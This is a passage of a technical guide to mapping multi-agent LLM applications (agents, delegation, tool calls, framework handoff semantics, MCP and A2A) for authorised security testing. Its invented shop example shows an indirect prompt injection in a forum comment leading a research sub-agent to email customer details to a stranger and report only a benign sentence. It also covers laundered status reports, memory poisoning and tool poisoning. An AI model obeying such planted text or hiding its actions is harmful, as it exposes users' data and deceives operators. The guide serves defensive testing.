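# Mapping multi-agent LLM applications for security testing: sub-agents, delegation and tool calls

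## How orchestrators, sub-agents and tools work together

A multi-agent application is a program in which several language models, or several copies of one model, divide a job between them. Each agent has its own instructions and its own set of actions it can take, and the user usually talks to only one of them. Customer-service desks, coding assistants and research tools often work this way. To find out whether a hostile message or document could make the application act against its users, a security tester needs a map showing which agents exist, which can send work to which others, and what each can do outside the application.

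Developers split work among agents because it sometimes improves results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Putting one agent in charge of several others raised the average score on a financial-analysis benchmark from 0.349 to 0.631. The same design lowered the score from 0.568 to 0.282 on a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before.

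### Agents, context and tool calls

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with instructions and tools, so that its output can cause actions. A model on its own only turns text into more text. At each step, the program assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives. It starts with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The tool schemas come next and give the name, description and parameters of each tool. The task and the history of the run so far come last.

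The model then replies either with plain text or with a tool call, a structured request for the surrounding program to run a named function with given arguments. The program, not the model, runs the function, adds the result to the context and starts the next step. The loop normally ends when the model replies without a tool call.

Kim and colleagues write this down compactly. Let *h* be the agent's history, *a* its action, *o* the observation that comes back, and π the model's choice of action. Then at step *t*:

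*a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ), and *h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ⊕ (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

where ⊕ means "append". The history starts with the task, and the program cuts it when it outgrows the model's limit. Two consequences matter for testing. The next action depends on everything in *h*, so text that gets into *h* can change what the agent does, whoever wrote it. And each agent has its own *h*: what one agent has read, another knows about only if some message or shared store carries it across.

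In a multi-agent application, the orchestrator is the agent that receives the request and decides which other agents work on it. Vendors also call it a supervisor, coordinator or manager. A sub-agent receives its work from another agent and usually doesn't interact with the user directly. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, treats this architecture as a single-agent one plus communication between agents and, optionally, a coordinating agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes the orchestrator as a hub that has information about all the other agents and picks the next one after reading the previous agents' reports.

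Delegation is when one agent passes a task to another. Sometimes the calling agent waits for the result and stays in charge, so the sub-agent behaves like a tool. In a handoff, the receiving agent takes over the conversation. Frameworks implement the two differently, but delegation where the caller waits is enough for a first example.

### One request, step by step

In this invented example, a shop's customer-service application has four agents. Desk, the orchestrator, can only talk to customers and send work to the other three. Orders can look up orders. Refunds can pay money back, but an employee must approve any payment above $50. Research can open web pages, save notes to the customer's file, and email suppliers from the shop's mailbox.

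A customer writes that the coffee grinder in order 4417 arrived with a cracked lid, and asks whether the warranty covers it and whether they can get a refund.

1. Desk's context holds its system prompt, a description of each sub-agent and the customer's message. Desk sends Orders a one-line task: find order 4417 and report what it was, what it cost and where it went.
2. Orders sees its own system prompt, the schema of its one tool and that line. It does not see the customer's message. It calls `look_up_order`, the program returns a long record, and Orders sends back a short extract: one grinder, $64, the delivery date, the customer's name and address.
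3. Desk asks Research for the warranty terms on this model, and includes the name and address in case the supplier wants them. Research opens the maker's warranty page and then a forum thread about the grinder. A stranger has left a comment there that addresses AI systems instead of people and tells them to send customer details to an outside address. Research's next output is a call to `email_supplier`, with that address as the recipient and the customer's details in the body. The tool reports success. Research then goes back to its task and returns one sentence to Desk: the two-year warranty covers cracked lids.
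4. Desk sends Refunds the order number and the amount. Since $64 is above the limit, an employee sees a request with those two facts on it and approves it. Refunds returns a confirmation.
5. Desk tells the customer that the warranty covers the lid and that $64 will arrive within five days.

That answer is entirely true, and the customer has a refund and no reason to complain, but a stranger now has the customer's home address.

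Desk left the forum comment and the email out of its reply because neither was ever in its context. Both exist only in Research's history, and Research returned one sentence from it. Kim and colleagues describe this as a general drawback of multi-agent designs, because agents must compress their context into messages and lose information in the process. A single agent doing the whole job would have had the comment, the email and the final answer in one history, although it too could have left the comment and the email out of its reply.

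An attacker can tell a hijacked agent not to report its actions to the user, as in one case in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of techniques used to attack AI systems. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025), a list of risks drawn from known incidents, includes silent data theft under its first entry, Agent Goal Hijack. The example is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant send out data without any visible sign.

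Even a careful orchestrator would not have caught this problem, because an orchestrator can check only what it receives. Research's sentence about the warranty was correct, and checking it would not have revealed the email. There is some evidence that orchestrators catch ordinary mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with an orchestrator. They attributed the difference to the orchestrator checking results before combining them. These growth figures are estimates, based on the text of the traces, of the extra work that failed coordination caused. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, multi-agent designs had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent.

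### Reaching, misbehaving and showing

Suppose a tester, with permission, plants the comment, asks about the grinder and reads Desk's polite reply. That reply isn't enough to record a pass, because it leaves three questions open.

- Can the input reach the sub-agent? Desk might have answered the warranty question without calling Research, or Research might have opened a different page.
- Does the sub-agent misbehave once the input arrives? Research might have read the comment and ignored it.
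- Does any sign of the misbehaviour reach the user?

The tester sees a clean reply if the comment never arrived, if it arrived and had no effect, or if it worked and left no sign. The application has failed only in the last case. The chance of seeing a failure from outside therefore depends on whether the comment arrives, whether it has an effect, and whether that effect is visible. The section on MASLEAK and ReMAS gives figures for this.

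The questions also call for different fixes. If a hostile page can reach Research, the developer can restrict which pages Research opens. If Research follows instructions on such a page, the developer can restrict who it can email. If nobody can see that it followed them, the application needs better records. A tester who reports only "the attack failed" doesn't tell the developer which of these defences held, or whether any did.

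Reading only the answer can mislead in the other direction too. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) has the example of an agent that announces it will disable a firewall. A test that scores text will count this as a failure, whether or not the agent ever called anything that controls a firewall. (The Alliance is a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for cloud computing, and red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent in order to find its weaknesses.)

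### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The stranger's comment was a prompt injection, which is text from a user, document or tool result that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. This is possible because instructions and other material reach the model through the same channel. Research received its system prompt, Desk's task and the comment as text in one context, and nothing in the loop marks the first two as instructions and the third as only material to read. An injection is direct if the attacker types it into the application, and indirect if the attacker leaves it where an agent will later read it, as on the forum. In an indirect injection, the user becomes the victim.

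The injection made Research obey the stranger, and this did damage because Research had access to the shop's mailbox and its customers' addresses, which the stranger did not. This is the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a trusted program into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. Triedman and colleagues trace it to a 1988 paper by Hardy. In OWASP's version for AI, an agent has higher privileges than the user it serves. OWASP gives the example of an agent that may query a database but does not check who is asking, so an attacker can get it to run queries the attacker could not run directly.

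With several agents, the confusion can spread from one to another. Triedman and colleagues distinguish the data that agents produce from the metadata that steers the run, such as status reports and error messages. An orchestrator uses the metadata to decide what happens next, and it assumes that sub-agents report accurately. If the forum comment had led Research to report that the warranty page would not open until Refunds had paid some sum, Desk would have received this as a status report from a sub-agent, with no sign that it originated with a stranger. The researchers call this laundering, because the attacker's request goes into a sub-agent and comes out as a trusted agent's output. No single agent need do anything that looks wrong given the information it has, which is a good reason to test agents together as well as individually.

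### The agent graph

The run took one route through the shop's application. A tester needs to know all the routes it could have taken, and a directed graph records them. Triedman and colleagues define a multi-agent system as a set of agents together with a set of connections, each leading from one agent to another. With *A* for the agents and *E* for the connections, the graph is

*G* = (*A*, *E*)

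and the pair (*x*, *y*) belongs to *E* when *x* can send work or text to *y*. The letters vary between papers. Triedman and colleagues write *C* for the connections, and so do Kim and colleagues, who keep *E* for the environment in which the agents act.

A useful security map must include tools and shared memories as well as agents, because the harm happens at the tools and agents can influence each other through the memories they share. Let *T* be the set of tools and *M* the set of shared memories. The nodes of the graph are then *V* = *A* ∪ *T* ∪ *M*, and *E* can contain a directed edge between any two of them. The map should also mark the nodes where outside text enters.

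For the shop, *A* is {Desk, Orders, Refunds, Research}, *T* is {`look_up_order`, `issue_refund`, `fetch_page`, `save_note`, `email_supplier`}, and *M* contains only the customer's file. The lines are as follows.

- Desk has a line to each of the three sub-agents, and each has a line back for its result. No line joins one sub-agent to another.
- Orders has a line to `look_up_order` and Refunds to `issue_refund`. Research has lines to `fetch_page`, `save_note` and `email_supplier`. Each tool has a line back to its agent.
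- `save_note` has a line to the customer's file, and the file has lines to Desk and to Refunds, because the program loads its notes into their contexts.
- Customers' text enters at Desk. Strangers' text enters at `fetch_page`.

A delegation path is a route through this graph from an input to a particular sub-agent or tool. The customer's message can travel from Desk to Research to `email_supplier`. The stranger's comment went from `fetch_page` to Research to `email_supplier` without passing through Desk.

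The graph also contains a route that a list of delegations would not show. It runs from `fetch_page` to Research, through `save_note` into the customer's file, and from there to Refunds and `issue_refund`. Research cannot call Refunds, but it can leave a note that Refunds will read, perhaps weeks later, when the forum thread is gone. MITRE lists this kind of attack under the poisoning of an agent's memory. The map includes stores because they can connect agents in this way.

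A graph shows what can happen, and a trace records what did happen in one run. Each trace is made of spans, and each span logs one model call, tool call or delegation. In the trace of the grinder request, the agents run in the order Desk, Orders, Desk, Research, Desk, Refunds, Desk, and the span for `email_supplier` is inside Research's turn. Testers can check traces and graphs against each other. One trace of a call is enough to prove that its line in the graph exists, but a thousand traces without a call from Research to `email_supplier` would show only that nothing in those runs triggered it, not that the line is missing.

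### Testing from outside and from inside

A black-box test uses only the application's public inputs and outputs. The tester sits where the customer sits. A white-box test adds access to source code, configuration or traces. In the grinder case the difference is stark: the black-box tester has Desk's two cheerful facts about the lid and the refund, while a white-box tester with the trace can read the recipient's address in the arguments of the tool call. (A black-box tester who has planted the address as well as the comment can watch for mail arriving there. That works only for harms the tester has thought of in advance.)

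Common testing tools also examine an application from the outside. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework for automating attacks on generative AI, sends prepared prompts, scores the replies and keeps a log, from which a team can calculate how often the model refused and how often an attack succeeded. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, PyRIT cannot observe tool calls by itself. If a team had used it to test Desk, it would have scored only a helpful answer about a coffee grinder. The Alliance still recommends starting with PyRIT because it can repeat a test many times, and one refusal proves little. But the Alliance advises teams to also connect the application to a system that records the actual tool calls, then compare what the model said with what the agent did.

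That comparison requires records. MITRE advises defenders to log an agent's intermediate steps, its decisions, the data it opened, the tools it used and its identity. The identity is easy to overlook, but if the shop's mail log shows only that "the assistant" sent a message, an investigator can't tell which of four contexts to search for the cause.

### What a finished map records

The graph shows how the application is structured. For testing, each agent also needs an entry that lists its role, inputs, tools and permissions, who can call it, and which approvals it needs before it can act. The entries for the shop would look like this.

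| | Desk | Orders | Refunds | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Talks to the customer, assigns work | Finds orders | Pays money back | Reads outside sources |
| Inputs | Customer messages, sub-agents' results, customer's file | Tasks from Desk, order records | Tasks from Desk, customer's file | Tasks from Desk, any web page |
| Tools | Delegation to three sub-agents | `look_up_order` | `issue_refund` | `fetch_page`, `save_note`, `email_supplier` |
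| Permissions | Reads the customer's file | Reads every customer's orders | Pays from the shop's account | Writes to the customer's file, sends mail to any address |
| Who can call it | Customer | Desk | Desk | Desk |
| Approvals | None | None | Employee, above $50 | None |

A tester using this table would start with the Research agent. It is the only agent that reads text from complete strangers, and it can send mail anywhere without approval. The shop required approval only for actions involving money, where the danger was obvious. The tester could see Research's risk from the table without running an attack.

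Permissions need their own row because a tool's name does not show how much it can do. Orders, for example, can use `look_up_order` to read every customer's orders, and if it does not check whose order it is fetching, one customer may be able to read another's. MITRE recommends that a tool shared by several agents take on the permissions and restrictions of whichever agent calls it. It also recommends restricting automatic tool calls once untrusted text has entered an agent's context, and asking for human approval in proportion to the consequences. Under these rules, the shop's Research agent could still read the forum, but any email after that would need an employee's approval. Approvals take time, as MITRE acknowledges, and approvers can judge only what they are shown. The employee who approved the grinder refund saw an order number and an amount, and would have seen the same screen if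 a poisoned note had prompted the refund.

Several public guides call for this kind of knowledge. OWASP's *Agentic AI* builds on threat modelling, the practice of working out in advance how someone might attack a system, and the first of its four questions is "What are we working on?", which a map answers. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the list of threats from *Agentic AI* to multi-agent systems. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025) is for builders, and OWASP followed it with a second version in November 2026.

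The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), written with OWASP's AI Exchange project, tells security teams to test single models in isolation, whole workflows and the dependencies between agents, and to check that agents keep to their roles. To test dependencies and roles, a team must know which agents exist and what each role allows. Pillar Security's *Untested Tool Chain and Multi-Agent Workflows*, an entry in the security vendor's list of risks, describes how, without such testing, every agent can pass its own review and an attacker can then chain a low-privilege agent to a high-privilege one along an untested route.

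*ATLAS* lists this kind of mapping as something attackers do, under the heading "Discover AI Agent Configuration", rather than as a task for defenders. Its four items correspond closely to the rows above: the data sources an agent can read, its tools, the events that trigger it (such as an incoming email or a new document), and the chains of calls that lead from user input or model output to a function that executes code. Attackers can get these details from configuration files and dashboards or, according to MITRE, by asking the agent which tools it has.

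## How common frameworks express delegation

Most developers use a framework instead of writing the agent loop themselves. A framework is a library that assembles each agent's context, runs the tools and passes work between agents. With one, a few words of configuration can define the delegation from Desk to Refunds on the shop's map. Those words also determine how much Refunds receives, which can range from one sentence from Desk to the whole conversation, including every web page that an earlier agent opened.

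### A handoff and an agent as tool in one library

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a good place to start because it offers both kinds of delegation. A developer who wants a handoff adds Refunds to Desk's list of handoffs:

```python
refunds = Agent(name="Refunds", tools=[issue_refund])
desk = Agent(name="Desk", handoffs=[refunds])
```

A developer who wants Desk to stay in charge turns Refunds into a tool:

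```python
desk = Agent(name="Desk", tools=[
    refunds.as_tool(
        tool_name="process_refund",
        tool_description="Pay a refund on an order.",
    ),
])
```

In both cases, Desk delegates by making a tool call, but the program handles the call differently in each. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the library presents a handoff to the model as a tool named after the receiving agent, so Desk's context contains a schema for `transfer_to_refunds`.

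With `process_refund`, the program starts a new loop for Refunds and gives it the text Desk wrote in the call. When Refunds finishes, the program adds its final message to Desk's history as an ordinary tool result, and Desk answers the customer. With `transfer_to_refunds`, the program stops running Desk and runs Refunds on the same conversation. Refunds answers the customer and returns nothing to Desk. The first design choice in OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* is therefore which agent owns the answer the user sees.

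The grinder request used agents as tools throughout, so the forum comment never reached Refunds. A handoff passes on much more, because the receiving agent gets the entire previous conversation by default. If the shop had no Research agent and Desk opened the forum thread itself before handing off to Refunds, then Refunds, the only agent that can pay out money, would have the stranger's comment in its context even if Desk had never mentioned it.

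To prevent this, a developer can attach an input filter, a function that edits the history before the next agent receives it. The library includes one that removes all tool calls. OpenAI's JavaScript version passes the filter three separate lists, so it can keep some items and drop others: the history from before the run, the items from earlier turns and the items from the current turn. Removing tool calls doesn't remove Desk's sentences about what it read, so a paraphrase of a hostile page could still reach the next agent.

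Two shops with identical code may also pass on different histories if they use different versions of the Python library. Version 0.6.0 began packing the earlier conversation into a single message at each handoff, and version 0.7.0 made this optional again, according to *pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*, a repost of the release notes. A tester should therefore record the library's version on the map. The tester should also check whether the developer has set `is_enabled`, which can switch a handoff on or off during a run. If the shop offers the Refunds handoff only to customers who have signed in, a tester who doesn't sign in won't find it.

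### Why the two leave different traces

Here is the refund as a trace, simplified, with Refunds as a tool:

```
Desk
├── model call: asks for process_refund
├── tool call: process_refund
│   └── Refunds
│       ├── model call: asks for issue_refund
│       ├── tool call: issue_refund
│       └── model call: reports to Desk
└── model call: answers the customer
```

And here it is as a handoff:

```
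Desk
├── model call: asks for transfer_to_refunds
└── handoff: Desk to Refunds
Refunds
├── model call: asks for issue_refund
├── tool call: issue_refund
└── model call: answers the customer
```

When the Desk agent calls the Refunds agent as a tool, Desk waits for Refunds to finish, so Refunds' spans are nested inside Desk's. In a handoff, Desk finishes first, and Refunds' spans appear beside Desk's. A program that rebuilds the agent graph only from span nesting would find the connection in the tool call but miss it in the handoff, where only the handoff span records that Desk sent the work.

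The handoff also saves a model call, because the receiving agent doesn't have to report back. For a customer who asks to buy coffee, LangChain's *Multi-agent* counts the same four calls with a sub-agent and three with a handoff. If the customer asks again, the sub-agent version needs another four calls, but the handoff version needs only two because the coffee agent is still in charge of the conversation. A black-box tester can take advantage of this, because after a handoff the next message may go straight to Refunds in the tester's own words, whereas with an agent as tool, Desk rewrites every request before Refunds receives it.

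### LangGraph: when the graph in the code is not the whole graph

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, asks developers to lay out an application as a graph. Its nodes are pieces of the program, and its edges determine which piece can run next. That sounds like the map a tester wants, ready-made. It often isn't, because in LangChain's sub-agent pattern the connection is hidden inside a function:

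```python
@tool
def process_refund(request: str) -> str:
    """Pay a refund on an order."""
    result = refunds.invoke({"messages": [HumanMessage(request)]})
    return result["messages"][-1].content
```

The function passes Refunds one message and returns the last one that Refunds writes. LangGraph treats this function as an ordinary tool. LangChain warns that the framework "cannot statically discover" sub-agents that run inside tool functions, and that a request for the state of the graph and its subgraphs won't return the state of those sub-agents. A tester who relied on that state would therefore find Desk but not Refunds.

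A LangGraph handoff does use the graph. Desk calls a transfer tool, and the tool returns an instruction to move to another node:

```python
return Command(
    goto="refunds",
    graph=Command.PARENT,
    update={
        "active_agent": "refunds",
        "messages": [last_ai_message, transfer_message],
    },
)
```

So the model delegates by making a tool call, which the program carries out as a graph transition. `Command.PARENT` means that `refunds` is a node in the outer graph, the one that contains Desk. The code passes on two messages, Desk's request for the transfer and an artificial acknowledgement of it. Models need a response to each tool call, so LangChain's *Handoffs* includes both messages to keep the history valid. Refunds receives these two messages and the conversation already in the outer graph, but not Desk's earlier tool calls. LangChain leaves those out because they cost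 money and can confuse the next agent. Leaving them out is also safer, because hostile text in a tool result isn't passed on with them.

For most handoffs, though, LangChain recommends using a single agent. The program stores a variable such as `current_step` and swaps the system prompt and tools when that variable changes. The shop's Desk and Refunds would then be the same agent at different moments, with one continuous history. Two entries on the map represent this best, with a note that everything the agent reads as Desk remains in its history when it becomes Refunds.

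Older LangGraph applications may use `langgraph-supervisor`, a package that builds an orchestrator and its connections in one call. LangChain no longer actively maintains it and recommends using sub-agents as tools instead.

### One tool for every sub-agent

In Deep Agents, a more complete toolkit that LangChain builds on top of its framework, the developer gives the main agent a list of sub-agents and the model calls them all through one tool. Desk would call `task` with `refunds` as one argument and a description of the job as the other. A log that records only tool names would show `task` three times for the grinder request, but not which agent did what. According to LangChain's *Subagents*, traces include the agent's name in the `lc_agent_name` field, so anyone who can read the traces can tell the agents apart.

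By default, Refunds would receive only the description. In the newer "fork" mode, still in beta, it would also receive Desk's conversation and system prompt. In both modes, a sub-agent inherits all of the main agent's tools unless the developer lists the sub-agent's tools. If the shop's developer gave Desk `issue_refund` for convenience and forgot to list Research's tools, Research could issue refunds too. A sub-agent also inherits the main agent's file permission rules, but any rules the developer writes for the sub-agent replace the inherited ones entirely, so it can have wider file access than the agent that calls it.

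The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for developers, follows much the same pattern. The model delegates through a tool named `Agent`. Anthropic lists three sources of sub-agents: the `agents` parameter in the code, text files in a folder named `.claude/agents/`, and a built-in general-purpose sub-agent that needs no definition. A tester who searches only the code would miss the other two. The sub-agent starts with a fresh conversation unless it is a fork, and it returns only its final message to the caller.

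Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, chooses a sub-agent by reading its description. Anthropic says the sub-agent's system prompt loads only when the sub-agent runs. This limits what a tester can learn by questioning the orchestrator, which has the descriptions in its context but not the full instructions.

Anthropic also runs agents as a hosted service, Claude Managed Agents. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions*, the developer gives the coordinator a roster of agents under the setting `multiagent`, and each agent works in its own thread with its own history. Threads persist, so if Desk sends Refunds another task an hour later, Refunds still has everything from the previous one. The agents share a filesystem, but not tools or contexts. On the shop's map, that filesystem is a shared memory with a possible line to and from every agent that has file tools, even though nobody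 declared one.

### Crews, group chats and shared transcripts

In some frameworks, the code doesn't explicitly link Desk to Refunds. In CrewAI, the developer groups agents and tasks into a "crew". In the versions released during 2025, setting `allow_delegation=True` on Desk gives it two tools, one for delegating work to a coworker and one for asking a coworker a question. Both take the coworker's name as an argument, so this one setting connects Desk to everyone else in the crew. Alternatively, the developer can choose a hierarchical process, and CrewAI will create a manager agent that assigns the tasks. The coworker receives the task and background that the caller writes, and its answer goes back to the caller.

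AutoGen, a Microsoft framework that grew out of research, supports both handoffs and group chats in which a model picks the next speaker. In its Swarm design, the developer writes `handoffs=["refunds"]` on Desk, and Desk calls a transfer tool. In a SelectorGroupChat, the developer lists only the participants, who all share the conversation. After each message, the program calls a model that reads the conversation and picks the next speaker. Refunds may therefore run without any tool call from Desk, and the trace then contains a model call that belongs to none of the shop's four agents.

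AutoGen now has a successor. Microsoft (2025) combined it with Semantic Kernel, another of the company's libraries, to make Microsoft Agent Framework, and Microsoft's *Agent Framework documentation* includes guides for moving from either one. Noqta, a tutorial site, dates version 1.0 to early 2026. Here the developer declares each connection explicitly:

```python
workflow = (
    HandoffBuilder(participants=[desk, orders, refunds, research])
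    .with_start_agent(desk)
    .add_handoff(desk, [orders, refunds, research])
    .build()
)
```

The framework then gives Desk a handoff tool for each of the three. An agent can transfer only along declared connections, and the workflow enforces this in code, as Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) emphasises. This defends against a hostile web page that might persuade Research to attempt a transfer to Refunds, because with this declaration Research has no tool for that transfer. The page's text can still reach Refunds because the agents share one transcript. Developers who want to pass on less can use agents as tools, where, according to Microsoft, the main agent "might provide only relevant information".

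The same graph can also behave differently in Microsoft's two supported languages. If the customer writes again after Refunds has answered, the Python version sends the message to Refunds, but the .NET version sends it back to Desk unless the developer has called `EnableReturnToPrevious()`. The second message of a black-box test could therefore reach an agent the tester doesn't expect.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) resembles the OpenAI library. In the 2025 releases, the developer sets `sub_agents=[refunds]` on Desk, and the model calls `transfer_to_agent` with the name `refunds`. Refunds then works from the same session history. To keep Desk in charge, the developer instead wraps Refunds in an `AgentTool`.

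### The same connection, side by side

This table gives the defaults for the line from Desk to Refunds. The entries for CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's ADK describe their 2025 releases.

| Framework | Where the developer declares Refunds | How delegation happens | What Refunds receives | What comes back to Desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, handoff | Desk's `handoffs` | Tool call, `transfer_to_refunds` | The whole conversation | Nothing |
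| OpenAI Agents SDK, agent as tool | Desk's `tools`, through `as_tool()` | Tool call | The text in the call | Final message |
| LangGraph, sub-agent as tool | Inside a tool function | Tool call | What the function passes, often just the task | What the function returns, often the final message |
| LangGraph, handoff | A node, plus a transfer tool | Tool call that triggers a graph transition | The outer graph's conversation, plus chosen messages | Nothing |
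| Deep Agents | `subagents` | Tool call, `task` | The task description | Final message |
| CrewAI | The crew, plus `allow_delegation` or a manager | Tool call by Desk or the manager | A task and background | An answer to whichever agent called |
| AutoGen, Swarm | Desk's `handoffs` | Tool call | The shared conversation | Nothing |
| AutoGen, SelectorGroupChat | List of participants | A selector's decision | The shared conversation | Refunds' message, in the shared conversation |
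| Microsoft Agent Framework, handoff | `add_handoff` or `WithHandoff` | Tool call | The shared transcript | Nothing |
| Google ADK, transfer | Desk's `sub_agents` | Tool call, `transfer_to_agent` | The session history | Nothing |
| Google ADK, agent as tool | Desk's `tools`, through `AgentTool` | Tool call | The text in the call | Final response |
| Claude Agent SDK | `agents`, a file, or built in | Tool call, `Agent` | The task, in a fresh conversation | Final message |
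| Claude Managed Agents | The `multiagent` roster | Coordinator starts or resumes a thread | The task, plus its own earlier turns | A result to combine with others |

"Nothing" means that control does not return automatically. If the developer also declares a handoff from Refunds to Desk, Refunds can transfer the conversation back.

### Delegation tools the developer never wrote

Most of the tool names in the table do not appear in the shop's own code. A model can act only through tool calls, so a framework has to turn each connection the developer declares between agents into a tool. For example, when the developer writes `handoffs=[refunds]`, the library generates the tool's schema. Docker's agent framework adds a `transfer_task` tool when the configuration file lists any `sub_agents`, as Docker's *Transfer Task Tool* shows.

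A tester who sees `transfer_to_refunds` in a trace may not find that name in the repository. A more serious problem is that a tester who lists an application's tools by collecting its function definitions will miss every delegation. Delegations are hard to spot in code because their declarations look like ordinary arguments to ordinary functions. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) aims to solve this by extracting them automatically.

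The generated descriptions are also worth checking, because the model uses them to choose where to send work. In Microsoft's framework, any reason the developer attaches to a connection becomes the tool's description. In Microsoft's example, a returns agent can escalate to a fraud agent, and the reason given is suspected fraud or abuse. The condition for escalating appears in neither agent's system prompt, so a tester who reads only the prompts will miss it.

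Some frameworks add connections, or even agents, by default. In the Python version of Microsoft's framework, every agent can hand off to every other agent if the developer declares no handoffs. With *n* agents, that makes *n*(*n* − 1) connections. The shop's four agents would have 12 instead of the three delegations on its map, and one of the nine extra connections would let Research, which reads strangers' web pages, hand off to Refunds. The .NET version has no such default. The 2025 releases of Google's ADK also let sub-agents of the same parent transfer to each other unless the developer forbids it, so the shop would again have a connection from Research to Refunds.

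Deep Agents adds a general-purpose sub-agent with file tools by default, much like the built-in one in Claude's SDK. To run it without sub-agents, a developer must switch off the default one and supply no others. Developers may not know about these defaults, so testers who interview a development team about its agents should check the answers against the framework's defaults.

### Tools that a server lists at run time

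A tester who knows these rules still can't find every connection by reading the application's code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools on separate servers. When an agent starts, its program sends the server a `tools/list` request and passes the tool schemas it receives to the agent, so the code may contain only the server's address.

Wang and colleagues include a small example in which a research agent can hand off to an operations agent, whose email tool is on an MCP server. The code includes the server's label and address and a rule that someone must approve each use, but not the parameters the tool accepts.

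Suppose the shop's payment company supplies `issue_refund` through an MCP server. The company could add a tool for changing bank details next month, and Refunds might gain access to it without any change to the shop's code. Some connections prevent this by restricting the agent to a fixed list of allowed tools. Because a server's tools can change over time and differ between accounts, the tester should request the tool list with the application's own credentials and date the result. Whoever runs the server can also put instructions in the tool descriptions that the agent may follow, a technique known as tool poisoning. The map should therefore show the server as an entry point as well as a set of tools.

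Credentials and tools can have different scopes. In Claude Managed Agents, each agent declares which MCP servers it uses, but the credentials apply to every thread in the session. Anthropic advises developers to limit an agent's access by declaring only the servers it needs. For example, a research agent that doesn't declare the payment server could not use it, even though the session holds its credentials.

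### Remote agents with a published description

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents send tasks to agents that run elsewhere, perhaps at another company. A remote agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that gives its name, address, skills and sign-in requirements. The calling program reads the card, sends a task and gets a result. The protocol does not require the remote agent to reveal its system prompt, its tools or its own sub-agents.

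If the payment company offered Refunds as an A2A agent, the agent card might list "refund an order" as a skill. The card wouldn't show whether Refunds passes the work to another agent or reads web pages while doing it. The shop's tester could map the connection to Refunds, but not what happens inside it. Testing beyond that connection would need the payment company's permission as well as the shop's.

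The remote agent needn't use the same framework. freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build a Multi-Agent AI System with LangGraph, MCP, and A2A* connects a LangGraph application to a CrewAI agent over A2A. A search for LangGraph's constructs would find only part of that system. A framework's ordinary handoffs may not reach remote agents. For example, the tool described in Docker's *Handoff Tool* works only between agents in the same configuration file. For each framework, a tester therefore needs to look for A2A connections as well as ordinary handoffs.

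### Sub-agents that exist only during a run

Some applications have no list of sub-agents because the model creates them as it works. OpenAI's Responses API, which programs use to call its models, has offered this in beta since 2026. When a developer turns on one setting, the model gets six actions: it can create an agent, send it a message, give it more work, wait for it, interrupt it, or list existing agents. New agents can create others, with names such as `/root/reviewer/tester`. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a run has no fixed limit on how many agents it can create or how deep the tree can go.

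All of these agents can use every tool in the original request. If the shop's developer put all five tools in one request, an agent created to read a forum could also issue a refund, which would undo the separation between Research and Refunds. The map is easy to draw because the agents all have the same tools, so one node can stand for all of them, with a line from that node back to itself.

OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes different rules for the company's separate Agents API. Sub-agents inherit the MCP tools that the developer has configured, along with the credentials for those tools, but cannot use function tools, which the developer's own program runs. Moving `issue_refund` from the shop's program to an MCP server, which an engineer might do purely for tidiness, would therefore give sub-agents access to it if the shop leaves it on the list of allowed tools.

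Claude Managed Agents sets tighter limits on delegation. A coordinator can delegate only one level down, to a roster of up to 20 different agents. It can call several copies of each and, if the developer allows it, create copies of itself. A tester can therefore list every kind of agent that might run, but can't predict how many will run.

In Deep Agents, the wording of a request can affect how the model delegates. If the developer has attached an interpreter, which lets the model write and run code, the model can start sub-agents from inside a loop, one for each file or support ticket. Under the toolkit's built-in instructions, the word "workflow" in a request is a cue to do this. Testers of such an application should send requests with and without the word, since the model may delegate them differently.

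Traces are the best record of agents that no longer exist. OpenAI's *Tracing* includes one from a real session in which a main agent created two sub-agents. The turn took 97 seconds and involved 11 model calls and 10 tool calls. One sub-agent ran a command, and the other fetched two documents through an MCP server. The main agent made two calls to create the sub-agents, three to wait for them, and one unrelated MCP call. A tester who looked only at the main agent's calls would have missed the command and the documents.

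Live event streams are less complete. OpenAI's stream for the Agents API shows when a sub-agent starts but can leave out the text that agents send each other. Anthropic's main stream shows when each sub-agent starts and finishes, plus anything that holds up the run, such as a request for permission to use a tool. In the grinder case, the shop required no approval for emails, so the main stream would have shown Research starting and finishing but not the email to the stranger, which would have appeared only in Research's own thread.

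## AgentSeer: tracing six agents and testing every step

With a full trace, a tester can return to any step of a run, add a message to what the agent received there, and see how the model replies. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues from University College London and the company Holistic AI did this at every step of a six-agent application. They tested whether a model that resists an attack when tested on its own still resists it in the middle of an agent's work. They found that it often doesn't, and called these weaknesses "agentic-only". Their method is useful to anyone mapping an application, but the experiment doesn't establish that the weaknesses exist only inside the application.

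### The application under test

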